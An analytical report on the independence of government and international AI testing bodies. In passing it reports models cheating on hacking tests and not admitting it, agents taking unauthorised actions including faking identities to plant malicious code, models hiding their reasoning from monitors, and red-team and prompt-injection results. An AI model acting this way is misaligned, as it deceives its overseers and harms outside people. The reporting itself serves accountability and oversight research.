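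Selling shares does not remove the conflict of interest created by the prospect of a future job. Below the most senior level, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which implies a later move, and the labs are an obvious place to go. A tester who hopes to work at a lab in two years has a reason not to offend it now. The taskforce relied on the standard civil service rules about later employment, which were written long before a few companies could offer testers many times their government pay.

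### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

In autumn 2024, the British institute, then known as UK AISI, and its American counterpart, US AISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

1. **The developer grants access.** Anthropic let both institutes use the model for a limited period before its release on 22 October. No British law obliged it to.
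2. **The testers receive a particular version.** They had a pre-deployment version of the model, and warned that an updated version might give different results.
3. **They do a trial run.** Staff tried early versions of their tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults that might make the model seem less able than it was.
4. **They fix what they find.** This meant rewriting instructions to the model or repairing the software environment in which it worked.
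5. **They run the full set of tests.** Each institute ran its own, though the two compared methods and discussed what the findings meant.
6. **They review the results and write them up.** At this stage staff still found and corrected a few bugs in the tasks.
7. **The company sees the findings first.** Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The public report followed on 19 November, four weeks after the model had gone on sale.
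8. **The institutes decide what to publish.** UK AISI withheld all its findings on biology. US AISI published its own.

The seventh step gives a company time to fix a weakness before customers can exploit it, and a chance to object to the findings before anyone else outside government reads them.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, which could use software tools to work through a task in stages. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command to run. The program ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back. This continued until the model finished or ran out of time. For hacking tasks, the tools included Ghidra, which converts compiled software back into a form people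 can study.

The institutes often scored such tasks by "Pass@N", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model gets ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and solves 14 of them at least once, its Pass@10 score is 35%. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. To show uncertainty, the institutes divided the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 16 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so a small set of tasks can distinguish only between models of very different ability.

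The tests may have underestimated what the model could do in use. Users would have months to discover tricks that the testers had no time to find, and the institutes spent far less on running the model than a human expert would have cost for the same work. But they tuned their agents to get the best performance from Claude, which helped it in comparisons with OpenAI's models. They did this deliberately because underestimating a new model's dangerous abilities would be the worse mistake.

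### The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American side relied heavily on published sets of questions, while the British side also used tasks that it had developed privately.

| Domain | US AISI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research | Findings withheld |
| Cyberattacks | Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges | Public and private tasks on finding software flaws, operating in networks and planning attacks |
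| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning tasks | Agent tasks in software, AI development and general reasoning |
| Safeguards | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Known public attacks, and attacks on the model working as an agent |

Private tasks are harder to build but avoid the problem, which Marcus raised in the Senate, of models that have already seen the questions.

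US AISI tested the model's biology skills with part of LAB-Bench, which has 1,967 questions in eight categories and includes scores from human experts with doctorates. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat both the experts and the other AI models at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The result with tools matters more for security because anyone misusing a model could also use ordinary biology software, but making a pathogen takes far more than answering questions about sequences.

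The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the findings on biology and on safeguards revealed significant shortcomings. As an advocacy group, the center had reason to stress the bad news. The institutes were much more guarded and said that nobody should take their results as a sign of whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had measured a few abilities at one point in time, with methods that were still developing. When Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework, he implied that somebody else would decide whether they passed, but the institutes only ran some of the tests and left the release decision to Anthropic.

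US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release on 5 December 2024. This time the tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not the safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the government tests of its model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also mentioned the tests of o1 but left out their results.

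### How deep the access went

Companies had promised early and deeper access in 2023, but access can mean the same chat window a customer gets, a version with its safety filters turned off, or a view of the model's private reasoning. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the Americans. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the institute had apparently received only the shallowest kind of access, whereas DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. An evaluator with such limited access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later uncover with more time and better techniques. The post inferred the level of access from Anthropic's silence, reasoning that the company would have mentioned anything deeper, so it is better evidence of what outsiders could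 learn than of what the institute received.

Access had improved by September 2025. According to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said then that government researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer to the public, and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

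Other labs have not always given the institute as much access as Anthropic has. When the institute studied whether models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train the leading models. Both may be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold training details.

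The institute now works with the companies as well as examining them. It has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it says it supports companies' safety-related decisions. Its red team, led by Xander Davies, recently took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, then reported the weakness so that OpenAI could try to fix it. Reporting weaknesses to the company probably makes models safer sooner than public criticism would. It also means the institute has a working relationship to protect, as ARC Evals did.

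### Mythos and the tests of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely because very few other people had first-hand knowledge of the model.

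One of the institute's tests that spring was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. This is stronger evidence than Amodei gave senators in 2023 because a government body defined the task, estimated how long a person would need and ran the models itself. A simulated network may still be easier to break into than a real one with staff defending it.

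The institute's next results were less favourable to the developers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) describes experiments in which the institute tested five leading models for cheating during hacking exercises. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when questioned.

In August the institute reported an accident in one of its own hacking evaluations. It had given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do with an attacker's tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one run, an agent made up identities to persuade the maintainer of a genuine open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that its model's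 behaviour had contributed to the accident, along with failures in security controls.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which the institute published on 1 October, reports that it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its work. The government had hired experts from the labs, but this did not prevent the kind of accident that several other organisations testing AI agents had around the same time.

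### Washington interrupts the tests

A few weeks after the August report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The timing made it look as though Anthropic might be punishing the institute for an embarrassing report. Ticong pointed out that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

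Another explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave as one reason "because they're American companies". This explains the refusal better than retaliation does, because the request also covered OpenAI, whose models had played little or no part in the August incident. The official also called this the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos in April.

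The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, apparently counting from the day the request became public. By that day, Anthropic had already been withholding Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks.

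In this case at least one company complied with a foreign government's request, whereas critics of voluntary access usually worry that a company will refuse because it has something to hide. A British law requiring developers to submit their models would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse Washington, or at least created a conflict for the two governments to settle openly. The problem would have remained, because the models and the companies would still have been in the United States.

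### Voluntary access and unwelcome findings

Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with building Inspect, testing software that other countries' institutes and independent evaluators now use. But they stress that it relies on the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They propose that it do more work that doesn't need early access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI developers are doing. This would give the institute more to do if a lab shut it out again, but wouldn't make it harder for a lab to do so.

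The institute has published a good deal that embarrassed the labs, including the cheating results and the report on Mythos 5, which suggests that it isn't holding back to keep them happy. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on pre-deployment tests to warn that developers' ability to oversee their own systems was weakening. Models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and had become better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed. These findings were probably unwelcome to companies that rely on reading that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

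The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons for this, particularly in biology, but it means that outsiders see only what the institute chooses to publish. They can tell from the published findings that it is willing to criticise the labs, but not whether it has ever softened or shelved a finding to keep its access.

The institute can criticise a company's models and still share the company's way of thinking about them. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute. In the letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current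 safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is an unfavourable judgement on the labs' safety work, but Amodei had called on governments to "pace the frontier" two months earlier. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing. The institute had its own test results to support the warning, so it did not need to take the idea from Anthropic, but the prime minister was hearing similar advice from his own experts and from at least one of the companies they examine.

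The institute's proposals are milder than its warnings. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to help an industry-wide effort to agree on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. A research body without legal powers could hardly have announced binding rules, and it makes sense to write standards with people who understand the systems. But the companies will have a say in the practices against which others may later judge them. A legal right for the institute to examine any frontier model offered in Britain would have been stronger, but ministers had not granted one by November 2026.

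## The US government's AI testing centre

The American institute that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its British counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. Like the British institute, it tests models that companies choose to hand over. Arguments about its independence were mostly about its staff's ties and beliefs in its first two years, but shifted to the White House in 2026.

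### Christiano's appointment

In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, above all for abilities that could threaten national security. A month earlier the technology news site VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if he got the post. The story relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people objected. They reportedly feared that the institute would be less objective because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

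The objection was more to Christiano's beliefs than to his years at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and someone who thinks that may well look harder for some dangers than for others. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules cover shares and jobs, so they would not apply to such beliefs.

The case for appointing Christiano was that very few people had done this work before. At OpenAI, he had helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Evaluators at his Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before its release. NIST knew a lot about measurement but had little experience with frontier models. Christiano's beliefs were also more likely to affect which tests the institute ran than how a model scored on them, and outsiders could check both as long as the institute published its work. In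 the institute's 2024 reports, only the tests of whether a model could do AI research had an obvious link to fears of an AI takeover.

### Agreements with the labs

The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference work. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. At the time, Biden's 2023 executive order also used the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models share certain safety results with the government (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which left the institute dependent on voluntary agreements.

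Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, took "safety" out of the centre's name in June 2025, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* also quotes his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre continued testing, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

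NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which let testers measure what an attacker could do after getting past a model's refusals. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. The centre probably had deeper access than the institutes had in 2024, and it got that access under an administration that had set out to loosen oversight.

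Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. The department did not explain the removal, and the link led first to an error message and later to the centre's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Nothing suggests that the agreements had ended.

The centre's mandate also pulls it towards industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as companies' main point of contact in government and says it should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It does not list loss of control over AI, which worried Bengio and Russell most. The centre must also help to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty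 is in tension with testing, because a report that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to act.

The centre is also short of money. Goldman notes that even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called it underfunded. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests the company's models. OpenAI may expect lenient testing in return, or it may want a competent federal tester whose findings customers trust. Because the request fits both explanations, it is not evidence of capture.

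### Kelly, Burns and Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". Her staff tested an Anthropic model a few months before she left. There is no sign that she treated the company leniently, and she left after a change of government that would have threatened any Biden appointee's job. But testers who see their director move to a lab may think they could do the same.

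Kelly was one of several former Biden officials whom Anthropic hired, and Goldman suggests that these hires may have damaged the company's relations with Trump's technology advisers. They may therefore have reduced Anthropic's influence, although critics of the revolving door usually assume that hiring officials increases a company's influence.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was out within days. Accounts of why differ.

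- A Commerce official told The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.
- Unnamed administration officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment.
- The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Hansen, in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

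These accounts are largely compatible. The department could have picked Burns without telling the White House, which then objected to his former employer. Only the Post's version explains the objection. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court at the time, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Burns's background created a possible conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. The usual remedies are selling shares and staying out of decisions about the company, and a fair rule would treat a recruit from Google the same way. If the Post is right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular. Government testers still needed Anthropic's model, though. Politico reported in the same month that the centre was testing Mythos's hacking skills despite Trump's ban on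 working with the company. Reuters relayed the report but could not confirm it (*Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, 2026).

The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement announced him as the "next Director" and did not mention this. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

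### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It created a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. According to Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would run a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

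A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute. CAISI could keep testing and sharing results inside government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

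The halt was partial. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July it and the British institute issued NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. The centre also continues to issue guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. Amodei's testimony on biological weapons did not include this comparison.

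Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the centre had stopped publishing such findings, and asked why. Khanna, a senior Democrat, had a political interest in the question, but Budd, the Republican who held the Senate's "Less Hype, More Help" hearing in March, had already asked the White House in June to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

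When government testers publish a report on a new model, outsiders can see which dangers they looked for, how many tasks they set and whether the model's safeguards were switched on. Other researchers can repeat the public tests and look for mistakes, such as the bugs that the institutes found in their own tasks in 2024. OpenAI's o1 system card left out the government results, but readers could find them in the institutes' own report. If a company announces a government test and no report follows, the public learns only that the test took place, and the company still gets credit for agreeing to it. Outsiders can't tell whether the result was reassuring or whether officials shelved an alarming one.

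According to the Journal, officials worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show attackers where to start. Britain had withheld its biology findings in 2024 for much the same reason. But testers can publish a summary and withhold the dangerous details. The published Kimi K3 assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. An American developer, unlike a Chinese one, can be expected to fix such a weakness quietly if officials warn it first. That justifies delaying publication for some weeks, as in 2024, but not for months.

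### Independence from companies and from politicians

The White House seems to have become involved in running the centre before the halt. A Commerce official told The Information that, about six months before October 2026, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to help manage it. That would be around the time Burns was removed. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration was now planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

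In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), attributes this to two former government officials who asked not to be named. An informal arrangement is hard to check, because it leaves the official chain of command unchanged and may produce few records. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a tester may have more effect on companies if the president listens to it.

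A testing body can be independent of companies without being independent of politicians. Its independence from companies depends on who pays for it, where its staff come from and who controls access to the models. Its independence from political superiors depends on who can dismiss its head, choose its subjects and stop a report. CAISI gets its budget from Congress, and neither Fall nor Raman came to it from a frontier lab, though it has relied on the labs for access from the start. In 2026 it lost most of its protection from the White House.

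Removing Burns kept a former Anthropic employee from overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, but it also showed his successors that the White House could end their appointments within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites his removal, the deleted announcement and the halt to reports as evidence that the administration could easily sideline the centre.

Political control can also give companies another way to influence what the centre publishes. A lab that wants to suppress a finding would otherwise have to persuade the testers or threaten to withdraw its models. If the White House decides what is published, the lab can complain there instead, and the testers may never learn who complained. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but anyone investigating company influence over CAISI would now need the White House's records as well as the centre's.

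People from the labs held several of the British institute's top posts in 2026, yet that August it reported the unauthorised actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The American centre, which was not led by anyone from a lab, was under orders to pause its public reports. Two bodies are too few to prove a rule, but in this case the leaders' previous employers were a poor guide to what each body published.

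Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to write the centre into law as a permanent part of NIST, which would make it harder to abolish. To protect the centre's findings, Congress would also have to limit who can dismiss the director and set deadlines for publishing results.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

Two policy specialists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, have proposed taking the choice of tester away from companies altogether. Their memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that the public has to rely on tests that AI companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they have picked. Under their plan:

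1. A new federal clearinghouse accredits evaluators that meet minimum standards.
2. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which help to support accredited evaluators and bring new ones into the market.
3. The clearinghouse decides which evaluator examines which company.

The plan is partly modelled on financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight supervises the firms that check public companies' books. Public companies still choose their own auditors, but under the plan an evaluator that gave a lab bad news would not need that lab's approval to get its next assignment. The fees would also help new evaluators survive without first winning a frontier lab as a client.

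The weakest part is that participation would be voluntary. Labs could stay out if they had something to hide, or stop paying if they disliked their results. If a few large labs provided most of the funding, the clearinghouse would have an incentive to please them. Congress could fix this by making the fees compulsory, though such a law would be harder to pass. Buyers or insurers might also insist on an accredited audit, but only if they saw a need for one.

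The clearinghouse would also need rules giving evaluators access to internal test results and to versions of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, a company could give its assigned evaluator only the chat window that customers use. The clearinghouse would also have few qualified evaluators to choose from. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a lab or with a lab's cooperation, so a strict ban on past ties might leave nobody able to run the harder tests.

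Political interference would remain a problem too. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private evaluators partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would itself be federal, and it would decide who may test and who gets the work. A White House that can remove the head of CAISSI and hold back its reports could put similar pressure on the officials who assign the evaluators. Many private evaluators would still help if each had a legal right to publish, because the government would have to silence all of them to keep a finding from the public.

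## The International AI Safety Report

The British and American institutes test AI models themselves, but the International AI Safety Report only summarises what others have published about the abilities and risks of advanced AI. It is written for governments and does not recommend policies. The latest edition, from February 2026, does not list a frontier lab as the employer of any of its writers. The labs can still affect the report by commenting on drafts and by publishing some of the evidence it depends on.

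### Who controls the text

The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report after the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In February 2024 it published the report's guiding principles, which it said were inspired by bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. An interim version came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. In late 2025 the team issued two shorter updates, the first on AI's abilities and risks and the second on safeguards. The second full edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

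Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, and the writers under him jointly have full discretion over its content. As Bengio wrote in *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the British government agreed that they should have complete independence. The government still supplies much of the administration and owns the copyright. In 2026, nine people from its AI Security Institute worked in the secretariat, alongside five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The UK government (2025) has promised to keep providing a secretariat until countries agree on a long-term international home for the report. The published rules don't make the AI Security Institute the report's editor, a role it would be a poor choice for because it needs the labs' goodwill to get early access to models.

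Many governments take part in the report, but their power over it is limited. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. In the foreword to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio thanked the panel for helping to shape the scope and later commenting on the full draft. By November 2025, the panel provided "technical feedback only", according to the International AI Safety Report's second update.

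No nominee in 2025 came from a frontier lab, although governments could nominate company employees and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The United States, home to most of the frontier labs, nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department that year but is not among the countries that the 2026 edition names.

### Writers and reviewers

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers besides the chair. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and non-profits, and two call themselves independent. One writer, Charlotte Stix, works at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models and therefore depends on the labs for access. The list gives only current posts, so readers could not tell from it whether a writer had left a lab the year before or still held shares in one.

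The 2025 edition lists the computer scientist Pascale Fung as a senior adviser who contributed "prior to taking up her role at Meta". It does not disclose when she began talking to Meta about the job, which is when a conflict of interest would have started. Fung is not among the senior advisers listed in the 2026 edition.

Companies take part openly as reviewers, and both full editions list them separately from civil society organisations.

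| Reviewers | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 14 | 18 |
| Large AI developers among them | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Civil society | 19 | 30 |

OpenAI appears only in the second list, and the Chinese developer Zhipu only in the first. The 2026 industry list also includes the consultancy Deloitte, the Korean internet company Naver and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

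The civil society list is longer and has grown faster. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, RAND and the Royal Society. Five of its organisations also each employed one of the 2026 writers: SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. No company on the industry list did. The "civil society" label is loose, since the list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

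The 2026 edition also acknowledges 71 informal reviewers by name without listing their employers, although it lists those of its writers and senior advisers. The reviewers include Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind; James Manyika, a senior executive at Google; and Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, who used to work at OpenAI.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups then comment on a consolidated draft. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". A company can therefore point out a mistake, recommend a paper or ask for milder wording, but neither companies nor governments can insist on a change or delay publication.

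Neither full edition prints the comments or the writers' replies. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states the principle that the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security. The steps are public, but outsiders can't see what Anthropic or Mozilla asked for, or which requests the writers granted. If the secretariat published the comments and replies, outsiders could learn far more about company influence than they can from lists of names.

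### Evidence that only companies have

The report's writers can cite a lab's documents without its permission, and the documents do not need to have passed peer review. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the writers, explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the writers use their own judgement, looking for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Not requiring peer review makes sense in a field where a paper can be out of date by the time a journal prints it. It also lets the writers cite system cards and model cards, in which companies describe a new model and their own tests of it.

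One of the main claims in the 2026 edition is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues support this with five documents, all from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies are the obvious source for their own decisions, but they are also the only source for the test results behind those decisions. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the extra safeguards were necessary, excessive or too late.

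The evidence on uplift comes mostly from the labs too. Bengio and colleagues discuss three studies that compared people who used a model with people who had only the internet.

- RAND and OpenAI each published a study in 2024. They found no effect or a small one, generally too small to be statistically significant.
- Anthropic published a study in 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. It found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks standing in for the acquisition of a biological weapon.

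Bengio and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed. They warn that the earlier studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and that better models soon made the results obsolete. They want larger studies to confirm the recent findings. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, had helped pay for another study but had not reported its results when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

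It is unclear which way a company would slant this evidence. A finding that its model could help a terrorist might bring regulation, but it might also make the model look capable and its maker responsible. Apart from any slant, the evidence has gaps because companies report their biological tests in varying detail and sometimes withhold the results. Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

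Outsiders contribute much more where they have access to the systems. The biology section reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, on a test co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Outsiders also surveyed specialised biological AI tools, many of which anyone can download. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe judged that 23% of the most capable tools had high potential for misuse, and the research group Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

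The International AI Safety Report relies on companies for its section on cyberattacks because they can see how customers use their models. To show that attackers, some of them linked to states, were using AI, Bengio and colleagues cite five sources, all marked as industry. One source describes an attacker who "relied heavily on Claude" to write malicious software. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI was probably less important than other factors in the attack trends where it seemed to have contributed, and note that incident reports rarely show with confidence whether AI caused a trend.

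The International AI Safety Report's second update of 2025 used company figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Developers reported that these attacks were succeeding slightly less often, but they also reported the unflattering figure that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI shared early results for o3, a model it had not yet released. Bengio added a note saying that the trends behind these results could have profound implications for AI risks, and that people should read the report's risk assessments with the new results in mind. At that point, there was no public information about what o3 could do in real use.

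### Counting the references in one section

The biology and chemistry section of the 2026 edition cites 81 different references. The report marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. By that rule, 18 of the 81, or 22%, come from industry.

The asterisk does not mark all company work. It is missing from the journal papers that introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaMissense models and from two Frontier Model Forum documents. The count below uses a slightly different rule.

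1. References with an asterisk go to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI if they came from one of those companies, and otherwise to other industry.
2. References without an asterisk go to the organisation that the entry names as author or publisher.
3. Papers that introduce a lab's own model go to that lab, whoever published them.
4. News articles have their own row. All remaining papers and books go to the academic row, since the entries do not give the authors' employers.

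| Producer | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs (OpenAI 7, Google and Google DeepMind 6, Anthropic 4) | 17 | 21% |
| Other industry, including the Frontier Model Forum | 5 | 6% |
| Governments and the World Health Organization | 3 | 4% |
| Think tanks, non-profits and third-party evaluators | 9 | 11% |
| Universities and other authors of papers and books | 44 | 54% |
| News articles | 3 | 4% |

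The academic row is the least certain. It includes the virology test, which a stricter coder would assign to a third-party evaluator. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper in the row on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-wrote three papers in the row. The true shares for government, evaluators and industry are therefore probably somewhat higher, and the university share lower.

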